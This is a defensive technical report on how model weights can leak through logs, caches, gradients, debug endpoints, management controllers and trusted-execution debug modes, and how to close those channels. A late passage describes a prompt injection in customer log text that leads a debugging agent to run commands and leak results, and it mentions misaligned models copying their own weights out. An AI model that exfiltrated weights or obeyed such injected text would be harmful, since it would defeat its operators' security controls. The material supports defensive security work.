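OpenAI's API returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. In each query, the researchers gave four tokens a bonus large enough to push them into the top five next to a fixed reference token, which revealed four scores. Extracting the matrix cost $4 for the model ada and $12 for babbage, with a typical error of at most 0.0007 per weight after correcting for the unknown matrix. The researchers also found the widths of two GPT-3.5 models, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed the widths, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

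In the example model, the final matrix holds about 1.5 percent of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because nonlinear steps separate the layers. Later work has done more to refine the theory than to extend the attack. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention weights, but in a simplified setting with no immediate practical implications.

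Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, examined how much more an outsider could learn about the final layer. Most models scale the last hidden state to a fixed length, which forces the scores onto a high-dimensional ellipse. Finding the ellipse would remove much of the uncertainty about the layer's weights, though an unknown rotation would remain (*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, 2026). The queries needed to find it would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, one of OpenAI's smallest models, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo prices. Finlayson and colleagues roughly estimate that the calculation for the larger model would then take thousands of years on 64 processor cores.

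An internal log removes this difficulty. In the example model, the unknown square matrix contains 67 million numbers. A recording of 8,192 final hidden states and their scores supplies the missing inputs, and the hidden states take up only 134 megabytes. Ordinary least squares then gives the final matrix without any ellipse.

### Cached attention data

While a model writes an answer, the server caches the outputs of two matrices in each layer, the keys and values, for every token so far, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In the example model, this cache takes up 328 kilobytes per token. The rank method that worked on the final layer fails here, because each of these matrices has 8,192 inputs but only 1,024 outputs, so the outputs can vary freely. But a thief who steals the cache and also has the hidden states that went into each layer can solve for both matrices by least squares.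 Together they make up about 2 percent of each layer's weights.

Recent research on cached and hidden data mostly concerns the opposite danger, that someone who already has the weights could recover a customer's text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes a method for rebuilding a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time, by trying candidate tokens until one produces the same hidden state. It presents a leaked cache as a natural application. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) recovers text from cached keys and values, though its direct algebraic method works mainly on the first layer's cache, in models whose matrices can be inverted. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports recovering the exact text in 96 percent of cases with its most accurate setting, and recommends treating last-layer hidden states as no less sensitive than the text.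 A leak of a company's weights therefore also makes its old activation logs readable.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how much a result changes when an input or a weight changes slightly. Ordinary model servers don't compute gradients, but fine-tuning services and tools that explain a model's answers do. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the simplest example. If a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, the gradient with respect to the inputs is the list of weights, so a single explanation containing that gradient reveals the whole model.

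They also proved that an attacker who can query the gradients of a two-layer ReLU network can recover its weights. The gradient stays constant until the input changes enough to switch a neuron on or off. The attacker moves the input along a line and searches for the points where the gradient jumps. Each jump equals one neuron's weights, apart from the sign, which a second step determines. For h neurons, the number of queries grows in proportion to h log h and does not depend on the number of inputs. The method has not carried over to language models, which take words instead of freely adjustable numbers and contain attention and other steps it cannot handle.

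Internal gradient logs avoid that problem because they cover each layer separately. If G_Y holds the gradients for a layer's outputs and G_X those for its inputs, then G_X = G_Y Wᵀ. This has the same form as Y = XW, so least squares can solve it for W. In the feed-forward example, the thief needs 28,672 independent rows instead of 8,192, because the number of rows must now match the layer's output width instead of its input width.

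The gradients for the weights themselves are dangerous because training changes the weights by adding small updates computed from these gradients. If a company fine-tunes a public model and logs every update, anyone with the logs can add the updates to the public weights and obtain the company's version. These gradients also reveal training data, as *R-CONV* (2024) shows by calculating a layer's inputs from them in a small image network.

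### Norms, histograms and other statistics

Monitoring tools usually reduce tensors to summaries such as the norm, which is the square root of the sum of a tensor's squared entries. One norm for each of the 560 matrices in the example model takes up about 2 kilobytes, and recording them again adds no information, since the weights don't change.

The norms of activations change with every token, and in theory each one provides an equation about the weights, but a norm reveals almost nothing without the inputs. Norms from 33.6 million independent tokens, together with the full inputs, would determine a matrix up to a rotation. But those inputs would take up 550 gigabytes for a single 470-megabyte matrix, and a thief who had them would probably have better material as well.

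A histogram contains more information than a norm, because it counts how many weights fall into each range of values. But it does not record their positions, and a network with its weights in random positions does not work. Small summaries can still reveal a model's origin. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses the standard deviation of each attention matrix, layer by layer, as a fingerprint to compare models from the Qwen, Llama and Pangu families. For the example model, this fingerprint is only 320 numbers. If leaked, they could be evidence that a company had secretly built on a rival's model.

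Summaries become riskier as each one covers fewer weights. If an engineer records the largest weight in every block of 32, the file contains 3 percent of all the weights, which exceeds RAND's yearly limit of 1 percent for environments with restricted output. The entries in the table assume one summary per tensor.

| Recorded data, most revealing first | What it can reveal about the weights | Suitable handling |
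|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of each matrix | The exact matrix, given enough independent tokens | Same as weights |
| Gradients and weight updates | Exact matrices, or a fine-tuned model whose starting weights are public | Same as weights |
| Outputs of whole layers | Rich training data for an imitation | Same as weights |
| Cached keys and values | Two matrices per layer, if the layer's inputs are also available | Same as weights, stored apart from hidden states |
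| Complete lists of scores | The model's width and a transformed copy of the final matrix | Inside the protected area |
| Histograms | The distribution of values, without positions | Ordinary internal data |
| Norms | The scale of each tensor, possibly the model's origin | Ordinary internal data |
| Loss curves | The progress of training | Ordinary internal data |
| Utilisation | A rough limit on the model's size | Ordinary internal data |

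*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, 2025) describes an attack that used memory traces to recover all the first-layer weights of a network with 11 inputs inside a trusted execution environment, with an average error below 1 percent. The traces recorded only which memory pages the program accessed after each instruction. The network was tiny, and ordinary profilers don't record that much detail, but a company should still treat instruction-level processor traces more strictly than timelines.

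Few organisations have written rules for this kind of data. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), an individual's draft proposal to an internet standards group, lists activations, hidden representations, cached state and diagnostics as sensitive model information. No standards body has adopted the draft.

### The cost to interpretability and safety monitoring

Interpretability researchers study how a model reaches its answers, and activations are their main data. A single layer's output takes 16 kilobytes per token, so the 50 gigabytes a year that RAND's SL4 example allows for a terabyte model covers about 3 million tokens, even if the company releases nothing else. Researchers often want far more, so they would have to work inside the protected area and take out only results, such as charts and short lists of examples.

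Safety monitoring is easier to reconcile with strict handling. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates, for example, whether a request is dangerous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at Google added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models. A simple probe for one layer of the example model multiplies each of the layer's 8,192 activations by a fixed number and adds the results. It can run beside the model and release only a score or alarm, so the activations never need to leave GPU memory.

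The company must control who can change the probe. Someone who can set its numbers can set one to 1 and the rest to 0, which makes the score a single activation. Collecting the 604-megabyte log for one feed-forward matrix this way would take 302 million scores. An attacker who controls many servers could collect these within days, so a new probe needs the same approval as new serving code.

Improving a probe also requires examples of its mistakes. For these, the company can store the prompts and recompute the activations inside the protected area when needed. A 1,000-token prompt takes up about 4 kilobytes, while its layer outputs take up 1.3 gigabytes. Recomputing the activations takes extra computing time, and the stored prompts need to be protected as customer data.

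Outside researchers lose more when a model's internals are hidden. Long and colleagues acknowledge that hiding internals also prevents safety evaluations that depend on them, and could help people who run harmful AI services. An ordinary company can let auditors into its protected area, but the auditors would then depend on it for computers, tools and permission to take their findings out.

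## Engineers' debugging access, from administrative endpoints to hardware debug modes

The side outputs covered so far are mostly files and messages, which contain only what the server recorded. An engineer with live access can choose what to look at. They can send commands to the running server, attach a debugger to it, or start it in a hardware debug mode, and any of these can expose the weights. A company can block all three, but a block at one level does little against someone working at a lower level. A firewall in front of the serving program does not stop an administrator with a debugger, and a ban on debuggers does not stop someone who controls the hardware beneath the operating system.

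### Administrative endpoints

A serving program offers each of its functions at a network address called an endpoint. The inference endpoint takes a prompt and returns the model's answer. Others let operators check the server's health, pause it, clear its caches or load new weights. These endpoints usually share one port, so anyone who can reach the inference endpoint can reach the others unless something in between blocks the request.

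Some of these functions return weights. In 2025, SGLang had an endpoint that returned a model's parameter tensor by name. The developers intended it for tests, and it returned only the first 100 rows by default, but the caller could ask for more. In the 80-layer example model, 100 rows of a query matrix contain 819,200 weights, and RAND objects to a function that returns even a single weight.

Many administrative endpoints now require a separate key. According to SGLang, endpoints such as the one that loads new weights from disk accept a request only if the operator has set an administrator key and the request includes it. The ordinary API key does not work for them. SGLang gives only examples of the endpoints this rule covers, so an operator with private weights should test the rest.

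vLLM assigns each GPU to a worker process, and its development mode adds an endpoint that can call any method on the workers. The workers hold the weights, and some of their methods exist to save or transfer them. vLLM's *Security* describes this endpoint as "extremely dangerous" and says that operators should never enable development mode in production. One environment variable turns it on, so whoever controls the launch configuration controls this too.

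A vLLM server requires its API key only on paths that begin with one of four prefixes. Anyone who can reach the port can pause the server, replace the model's weights or start the component that receives new weights during training, all without the key. One unprotected endpoint also runs ordinary inference, so a company that relies on the key alone may be letting outsiders use its model for free.

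vLLM recommends a reverse proxy, a program that receives all requests first and passes on only those for listed endpoints. A list of permitted endpoints is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a new release can add endpoints that nobody has thought to forbid. But the proxy sees only the path. vLLM accepts plugins that add endpoints of their own, and it does not yet check for conflicts, so a malicious plugin could take over the path of the chat endpoint and return something else. vLLM loads no such plugin unless the operator names it, and the company should review each one as carefully as the serving program itself.

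Besides its HTTP port, vLLM can accept commands through an optional gRPC interface that has no authentication or encryption. Servers that share a model exchange activations and cached attention keys and values over connections that vLLM's documentation describes as insecure by default. PyTorch, which handles much of this traffic, accepts connections from anywhere and sends its messages unencrypted. Without accessing the serving program, an intruder on that network could record the activations and cached keys and values, which need the same protection as weights. The operator therefore has to isolate the whole network between the servers.

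### Servers that copy weights from each other

Some serving programs send their weights over the network on purpose. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025), from the organisation behind SGLang, describes a feature that lets a new server copy the weights from one that is already running. DeepSeek-R1, an open model of about 600 gigabytes, takes several minutes to load from a local disk but seconds this way. vLLM Ascend's *RFork Guide* describes a similar feature in a plugin that runs vLLM on Huawei's Ascend processors.

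A new SGLang server can copy weights from a running one in two ways. In the first, the new server sends an HTTP request to the running server, and the two set up a communication group for each pair of GPUs. The running server then broadcasts its weights over these groups, which slows its responses to customers. In the second, the new server requests the memory addresses of the weights and the keys that permit the network card to read them. It then reads the weights directly from GPU memory without interrupting the running server's GPU. This is better for customers, but a monitor that watches only GPU activity would not detect the copy, which would be visible only in network traffic.

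On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six flaws in SGLang reported by Apoorv Dayal. One of them, CVE-2026-15978, lets a remote attacker take all of a model's weights if the operator has set no API key. One endpoint sets up a broadcast of the weights, and another starts the transfer. CERT/CC does not name the feature responsible, but the description closely matches the broadcast version above. If that is right, the code worked as its developers intended and lacked only a check on who was making the request. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function and lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. CERT/CC had tried and failed to coordinate with SGLang's maintainers, and there was no patch when it published.

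*CVE-2026-15978* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, the usual score for a remote flaw that exposes data but does not let the attacker change or stop anything. The scale ignores what the data costs to replace, so a company that patches in order of severity might fix several less harmful flaws first. The flaw matters little to most SGLang users, who run open models that anyone can download, but it matters a great deal to a company that uses SGLang for a private model or a private fine-tuned version.

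Two of the other flaws also involve administrative or debugging functions. An endpoint that reports server settings returned the API keys as well if the operator had set only an administrator key. An optional component called the dumper let attackers run code on the server when its port was open.

SGLang has a related feature for a single machine. When a serving process crashes, its replacement normally has to load the weights again. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a background program, one per GPU, that keeps the weights in GPU memory while the serving process restarts. The new process connects to it through a local socket (a connection between programs on one machine) and receives handles that give it direct access to the weights. The background program keeps a fingerprint of configuration details such as the model's path and number format. This fingerprint helps catch a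 mismatched model, but it doesn't keep out intruders because those details are hardly secret. The socket's file permissions should therefore give access only to the serving program's account.

A company can keep the speed of such features by requiring the receiving machine to prove its identity first. Thiergart and colleagues propose requiring AI chips to authenticate each other with keys built into the hardware before they exchange data, without trusting the servers they are installed in. An outsider's computer would then receive no data even if it reached the endpoint.

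### The Ollama memory disclosure

An endpoint can also export memory that its developers never meant it to read. On 5 May 2026 the security company Cyera described such a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer or server. Cyera called the flaw, CVE-2026-7482, Bleeding Llama. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research on machine account security, explains how it worked.

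Ollama lets users upload a model file and convert it to another number format. The file specifies the shape of each tensor, and Ollama did not check that shape against the amount of data that followed. If a file declared a tensor of a million 16-bit numbers but contained only a thousand, the conversion would read those 2,000 bytes, then almost 2 megabytes of whatever came next in the program's memory, and write all of it into a new model file as weights. Converting from 16 to 32 bits loses no information, so an attacker could reverse the conversion and recover the original bytes.

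The attacker could then retrieve the file using Ollama's function for uploading models to a registry, choosing the destination through the model's name. None of this required a password. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, and the flaw scored 9.1 out of 10.

The leaked memory contained users' prompts, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and environment variables, which often include passwords. NHI Mgmt Group does not list weights among the leaked data, though the memory could in principle have held a fragment of another model if the server was converting one at the time. The case is relevant mainly because the data left in a legitimate format through a legitimate function, so a filter that recognised weight files and let them go to a registry would have let this file through.

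The immediate fix is to check the declared size of each tensor against the data. For a company with private weights, the upload function deserves at least as much attention. If it accepts any destination, someone who can call it may be able to export a whole model without exploiting a memory flaw. NHI Mgmt Group recommends restricting uploads to approved registries, and a server that only answers prompts does not need the function.

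### Debuggers and root access on Linux

Engineers who can log in to a server can inspect it without using its endpoints. In a container cluster, they usually open a shell (a command line on the machine) through the cluster's management system, so that system's permissions determine who can inspect a model server.

An engineer attaches a debugger by giving it the number of a running process. The kernel checks that the engineer either owns the process or has administrator rights, then pauses the process. The debugger can then read and change the process's memory. Linux also presents each process's memory as a file, with similar permission checks, so a simple program can copy the memory without pausing the process.

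Weights spend only a short time in host memory, but this protects them less from a debugger than from a CPU crash dump, because a debugger can also make the process run new code. The serving program can access the weights on the GPU, so a debugger can make it copy them into host memory and save them. Python 3.14, released in October 2025, makes this kind of access easier with an interface for running a script inside a Python program that is already running, which is convenient for finding out why a server has stalled. The interface needs the same rights as a debugger, and an operator can turn it off at launch or leave it out when building Python.

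NVIDIA's debugger can read GPU memory directly. An engineer normally has to attach it before a fault or work from a dump afterwards, but a CUDA option, turned on by an environment variable, lets the engineer attach it after the fault. According to vLLM, the option stops the GPU as soon as an exception occurs, leaves the full memory intact and waits for a debugger. It writes no file, so there is nothing to delete or steal later. But the server stays down until an engineer arrives, and the engineer then has an interactive session with access to every weight on that GPU. A serving program that refuses to start when the variables for GPU dumps are set should also refuse when this option's variable is set.

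Linux can restrict debuggers with a setting called ptrace_scope, which has four levels:

| Level | Who can attach a debugger to a running process |
|---|---|
| 0 | The user who owns it, and administrators |
| 1 | The program that started it, a program it has approved, and administrators |
| 2 | Administrators only |
| 3 | Nobody, until the machine restarts |

Ubuntu uses level 1 by default. Level 3 suits a production model server, and it also blocks access to the file that represents a process's memory. But an administrator with root rights can load a kernel module, which can read any process's memory regardless of the setting.

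Kernel lockdown, part of Linux since version 5.4 (2019), limits what root can do to the kernel. In integrity mode, root cannot change the running kernel, for example by loading an unsigned module or writing to kernel memory. Confidentiality mode also stops root from reading kernel memory, which disables several tracing tools. Root can switch from integrity to confidentiality mode but cannot switch back without a restart.

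Lockdown's confidentiality mode protects secrets in the kernel but not the serving program's memory, since root can still attach a debugger to an ordinary program. A model server needs both lockdown and level 3 of ptrace_scope, because each closes a gap in the other. Even then, the GPU driver is part of the trusted software. Lockdown can require the driver to have a valid signature, but it cannot detect whether one of the driver's functions lets root access GPU memory.

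A user with root access can bypass both settings more simply by restarting the machine with different ones. Restarting clears the weights from memory, but the changed system loads them again and can save a copy if it can obtain the decryption key. Operating system settings therefore protect weights only if access to the key depends on those settings.

### Management controllers and debug ports

Most servers contain a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor and software, and often its own network port, and it keeps running when the server is off. Engineers use it remotely to restart a server that has stopped responding, watch it start up, update its firmware or boot it from a disk image on another machine. Without BMCs, someone would have to go to each failed machine, which is impractical in a data centre with thousands of servers.

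A BMC that can boot a server from another disk can replace the server's operating system, including all the settings above. Some BMCs can also access the main processor's memory. Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny showed in 2018 that an intruder who took over the BMC in a line of HPE servers could read and write that memory while the server was running. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, BMC software that several server makers use, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

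If a company limits traffic only on the main network and leaves the BMC on a separate management network, an intruder could also send the weights out through the BMC's network port. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for these ports, a terabyte takes 2.2 hours. Many engineers need the BMC only to see the text that a server prints as it starts. A serial cable can carry that text at 115,200 bits (about 11.5 kilobytes) per second, and would take 2.75 years to send a terabyte. A company can give on-call engineers the serial line and reserve the full BMC for a few people with physical access.

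The processor's own debug ports sit below the BMC. JTAG, an industry standard originally designed for testing circuit boards, lets an engineer use a few wires to stop a processor, step through its instructions and read its registers and memory. Operating system settings don't apply because the operating system is stopped too. Manufacturers need the port to test their chips, and they normally lock it before sale, either permanently by burning fuses in the chip or with a cryptographic password.

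Some servers connect the processor's JTAG port to the BMC so that engineers can debug the processor remotely. An intruder who controls the BMC could then use the port over the network, without physical access to the machine, if the processor's lock is open. Operators should ask the server maker whether this connection exists and have it removed from machines that hold weights.

A chip can let others detect an open debug port by deriving its attestation key partly from the state of the debug lock. An unlocked chip then signs with a different key and fails the check. The BMC is harder to cover because the main processor's attestation normally doesn't cover the BMC's software, which needs a separate attestation. Designers of trusted execution environments avoid the problem by treating the BMC as hostile and encrypting the host memory it might read.

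### Debug modes in trusted execution environments

Trusted execution environments block access by the host's operator, which makes faults inside them hard to diagnose. Manufacturers therefore added debug modes that remove some or all of this protection. A remote verifier can detect these modes through attestation, but how they are reported varies by product.

An attestation contains a measurement, which is a hash of the software the environment started with. A hash is a short code that changes if the software changes at all. The table describes the designs as of 2025.

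| Technology | What it isolates | What debug mode exposes | Where the attestation shows it | Measurement in debug mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program | All protected memory, for reading and writing | A debug bit among the attributes | Unchanged |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Its memory and processor state, to the host | A debug bit among the attributes | Unchanged |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Its memory, which the host can have decrypted | A debug bit in the guest policy | Unchanged |
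| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine with no disk or network | Its console output | The measurements themselves | All zeros |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | A GPU | Activity that profilers and debuggers need to see | A debug status in the attestation token | Test before relying on it |

In the Intel and AMD designs, a verifier that checks only the measurement can expose the weights. Suppose a company has approved an image with a certain hash, and an intruder who controls the host starts that image with debugging on. The hash matches because the software is the same, so a verifier that ignores the debug bit releases the key, and the intruder then reads the weights from memory. An SGX enclave in debug mode derives different storage keys, so it cannot open files that the production enclave encrypted for itself, but this does not protect a key supplied from outside the enclave.

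In AWS's design, this mistake is much harder to make. When a Nitro enclave runs in debug mode, its measurements are all zeros, so a verifier that compares them with the approved values will reject the enclave even if the verifier's author doesn't know about debug mode. Nitro's debug mode also exposes less. It lets the parent, the ordinary virtual machine that hosts the enclave, read the enclave's console, which won't reveal the weights unless the program prints them.

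NVIDIA's debug setting, called devtools mode, keeps the general arrangement of confidential computing but lets the company's developer tools work. An operator should put one GPU into this mode, request an attestation and confirm that the key server rejects the attestation.

With all five technologies, an engineer has to choose the mode before the protected workload starts. Nobody can switch a running SGX enclave or protected virtual machine into debug mode to look at the weights it has already loaded. The engineer has to start a new one, which has no weights yet and must request the key again.

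Turning off the hardware debug bit blocks only debug access from outside a protected virtual machine. The machine can still contain an ordinary remote login service, a debugger and a copy of vLLM in development mode, and its attestation will correctly show that hardware debugging is off. Whoever checks the attestation therefore has to know what the measured image contains. The measurement must also cover the launch settings, because one environment variable can change what the same program exposes. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would place systems with direct access to weights in Weight Enclaves, isolated network segments that run only tested and signed code. It bans interactive coding environments there, which would rule out most of the live debugging described above.

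### Releasing the key only with debugging off

A company can use these properties to make the weights unreadable on any machine where someone has turned on debugging, for example with Nitro Enclaves and AWS's key service.

1. The company builds the enclave's image, and the build tool calculates its measurements, including a 384-bit hash of the whole image. Reviewers approve the image with that hash.
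2. The company encrypts the weights with a data key and encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the key service. The master key's policy allows decryption only for a request whose attestation contains the approved hash.
3. The enclave starts without any key to the weights. It generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the Nitro hypervisor, the software that isolates it, for an attestation. The hypervisor combines the measurements with the enclave's public key and signs the result.
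4. The enclave sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key service. It has no network connection, so its parent relays the message.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with the policy. If they match, it decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key.
6. The enclave uses its private key to recover the data key, then decrypts the weights. The parent has relayed every message but cannot read the data key.

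An intruder on the parent could save a valid attestation and send it again later. The key service would accept it but encrypt the response for the enclave, whose private key the intruder does not have.

If an engineer starts the same image in debug mode, the hypervisor fills in zeros at step 3, the comparison at step 5 fails, and the enclave never gets the weights. The engineer still gets a working enclave with a readable console and can load random weights into it, which is enough to debug many of the faults discussed earlier. The procedure prevents an enclave in debug mode from receiving the real weights, without relying on anyone to delete them first.

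The weak point is the policy at step 2. A developer who wants to test the procedure in debug mode can write a policy that accepts zeros, and if that policy reaches production, the key service will release the key to any debug-mode enclave that has permission to use it. A second rule that allows decryption without an attestation would have the same effect or worse. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore obtain the weights, so the company has to restrict that right as closely as access to the weights. The company also can't take the key back after step 6, because the enclave holds the data key until it stops. A change to the policy affects only enclaves that start later.

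AWS Nitro Enclaves have processor cores and memory but no GPU, so they can't run a large model. The same procedure can protect a large model in a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The key server must then check two attestations, one from the processor and one from the GPU, each with its own debug setting. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on the processor's trusted execution environment, so a GPU with debugging off gives little protection if the host can access the memory of the virtual machine that controls it.

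### Erasing secrets before repair

Key release protects machines that have not yet loaded the weights, but a broken machine may still hold secrets when it is sent for repair. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, addresses this by tying debug access to erasing those secrets.

An OpenTitan chip records its life-cycle stage in memory that can be written only once. It begins in test states, in which engineers have full debug access, and moves to a development or production state before use. In production, the debug port is closed. A chip that needs repair can enter a state called RMA (return merchandise authorisation) only if someone presents the right unlock token, and the port is open again in that state.

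When the chip accepts a request to enter RMA, its flash controller first erases the storage that holds the manufacturer's secrets, the owner's secrets and all other data. The chip records the new state only after this erasure, and opens the port at the next restart. A power cut halfway through therefore leaves a chip that is missing some data but still closed. A chip cannot go back from RMA to production, so nobody can open one, alter it and return it to service. An owner who wants no repair option can choose a variant of the production state from which the chip cannot enter RMA.

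The same rule would suit a GPU server. An H100 could overwrite its 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds at full memory speed, but erasure also destroys evidence. A technician who suspects a faulty memory chip can write test patterns to it and does not need the old contents. An engineer investigating a rare software fault wants exactly what was in memory when the fault occurred, and CUDA has an option to halt the GPU to preserve it. A company can reasonably require erasure for every hardware repair, but if it bans preserving memory for software faults, some of those faults will stay unexplained.

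### Forged attestations, authorised insiders and AI agents

The key server trusts a signature from a chip, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to undermine that trust. In early 2025 Google's researchers disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check their microcode, the processor's low-level instructions. The flaw let a host administrator load altered microcode and defeat SEV-SNP's protection. AMD fixed it, and because attestations include version numbers, a key server can refuse machines without the fix, though this check doesn't protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

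Physical access is harder to defend against. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a processor and its memory modules. The device costs less than $1,000 to build, and the researchers used it to extract keys that Intel processors use for attestation. Anyone with such a key can sign a statement that debugging is off on a machine where it is fully enabled. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the commercial products' threat models exclude physical attacks, so buyers cannot expect the manufacturers to treat this as a defect. A company can reduce the danger by accepting attestations only from chips that it has registered and keeps in guarded rooms. A key from a processor bought elsewhere then won't work, so the attacker needs to reach one of the registered chips.

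Many key policies accept any image signed by the company, which lets engineers release a new version without changing the policy. Under such a policy, an employee with access to the signing key can sign an image that contains a remote shell. The attestation will be genuine, with a valid signature and debugging off, so the key server will release the key. A policy that lists the exact hash of each image is safer because the employee would also have to change the policy, but someone has to update it with every release. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise operations on weights, one of them a custodian with the highest level of clearance.

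Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips do not prevent an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to extract data. For example, one diagnostic function might copy a tensor into a buffer to compute its checksum, and another might return the buffer's contents to help engineers examine network errors. A reviewer who looked at each function separately could approve both, although an attacker could use them together to read the tensor.

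AI agents now do much of the debugging at AI companies, and they can exceed some of these controls' limits much faster than people can. A person might run a few dozen diagnostic queries in a day. An agent that makes one query per second and receives a kilobyte each time collects 31.5 gigabytes in a year. It would reach RAND's limit of 1 percent of a terabyte in about four months, and a hundred agents would reach it in a little over a day. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined output of all agents, as with logs from a fleet of servers.

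An agent can also follow instructions in the material it reads. If it searches logs that contain customers' questions, an attacker can write a question that tells the agent to run a certain diagnostic command and include the result in a ticket. The attacker doesn't need an account on the server if the agent can access both the logs and a debugger. Companies can give log access and debugger access to separate agents, or let the agent that reads customer text propose commands from a fixed list and have another system check each one.

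The SL5 draft counts misaligned or compromised models, including those that try to copy their own weights out, as a kind of insider threat, but its first version contains no measures specific to them. It does keep AI agents' experimental code out of the Weight Enclaves and confines it to restricted machines elsewhere on the network. That separation works for research, but an agent that repairs the production servers needs some access to the systems that hold the weights. Its tools there should meet the same "hard to abuse" requirement that RAND sets for people.

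## Specifying the API as the only permitted output

A company that closes side outputs one at a time can miss a channel that a new software release adds. A formal specification avoids this by stating mathematically what any output may depend on. A proof then has to show that every output complies, including outputs no reviewer thought of. The difficulty is permitting the model's answers, which depend on the weights, while forbidding every other output that depends on them.

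### The server as a state machine

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a computer system as a state machine. A fixed function determines how each command changes the system's state, and a second function determines what each user sees in each state. The paper assumes that this output function includes everything the system shows its users, and it does not try to describe the other ways users could presumably learn things. The assumption is a large one for a model server, because a designer could easily leave crash dumps or profiler files out of the output function.

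The state of a model server contains the weights W, the requests in progress, the caches and the settings. At each step, the server receives a request r, which may be empty, and an input e from its environment. The environment includes the clock, the scheduler's choices and random hardware faults. The server then moves to a new state and produces one output on each channel:

(s′, a, o₁, …, oₙ) = step(s, r, e)

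Here s is the old state, s′ is the new state and a is the API output. Each of the side outputs o₁ to oₙ has its own stream, such as logs, telemetry or crash dumps. Most of them are empty at most steps. For a whole run, r and e are the full sequences of requests and environment inputs, A(W, r, e) is the sequence of all API outputs, and O(W, r, e) is the sequence of all side outputs.

If the environment supplies every clock reading, the specification treats computation time as independent of the weights. It is safer for the environment to supply only the starting time and for the model of the server to add a duration for each step.

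### Two sets of weights with the same answers

Goguen and Meseguer called their security property noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would change nothing that the second group sees. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, note that research on programs usually applies the idea to data, so that changing a secret must leave the public outputs unchanged. For weights, the property is:

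For all W, W′, r and e: A(W, r, e) = A(W′, r, e) and O(W, r, e) = O(W′, r, e)

W and W′ are any two sets of weights for the same architecture. No useful model server has this property. If a customer asks for the capital of France, a trained model answers "Paris", while the same architecture with random weights produces gibberish. A password checker has the same problem, as Sabelfeld and Sands point out, because even a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong. Such systems need declassification, a deliberate exception that releases some information about a secret. A model server needs one for its answers:

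For all W, W′, r and e: if A(W, r, e) = A(W′, r, e), then O(W, r, e) = O(W′, r, e)

If two sets of weights give the same API outputs under the same requests and environment, every side output must also be the same. This requirement closely follows an existing definition, delimited release, in which the programmer lists the expressions that a program may release. Any two runs that have the same values for those expressions must produce the same public outputs. For a model server, the list contains only the API outputs.

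For example, suppose a tiny model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. For the inputs 1 and 1, weights of 2 and 3 give an answer of 5, and so do weights of 1 and 4. If the server logs the largest weight, the log contains a 3 in the first case and a 4 in the second, so the server fails. One such pair is enough for a failure, but passing requires a proof that covers all pairs, because a large model has too many to test.

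The definition does not restrict the answers themselves. Customers can still train an imitation model on them, and the definition also allows a log that stores every answer in full, even though such a log exposes customers' text. A company needs separate rules for imitation and logging.

### Testing four log entries

| Log entry | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request length | Passes | It depends only on the request |
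| Answer length | Passes if the customer receives the whole answer | Anyone can count it from the API output |
| Latency | Fails unless the specification treats timing as part of the API output | Weights can change the speed without changing the answer |
| "Overflow in layer 37" | Fails | Weights can cause an overflow without changing the answer |

Logging the request length is safe because the server can count the tokens before the model runs. Logging the answer length is usually safe too, but some services use a filter that replaces an unsuitable answer with a fixed refusal. One set of weights might produce an unsuitable answer of 200 tokens and another might produce one of 900, but the customer would receive the same refusal. If the server logs the length before the filter runs, the log entry is unsafe because it contains information about the weights that the API output does not.

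Logged latency can reveal information about model weights that the API's answer does not on any server that uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The server keeps only the tokens that the large model would have chosen. If the large model always chooses the most likely token, the small model's weights affect the latency in the log but not the text the customer receives. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, the small model drafts four at a time and each pass takes 20 milliseconds. If every draft is right, each pass yields five tokens, because the check also produces the next one, and the answer takes 0.4 seconds. If every draft is wrong, the same answer takes 100 passes and 2 seconds.

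Many noninterference proofs exclude timing because they cover what a program outputs, not how fast it runs. But once a server writes a latency to a log, that latency is an ordinary output, and the proof has to cover it. The same is true of a GPU's temperature and power draw, which monitoring tools routinely collect and which depend slightly on the numbers the GPU multiplies.

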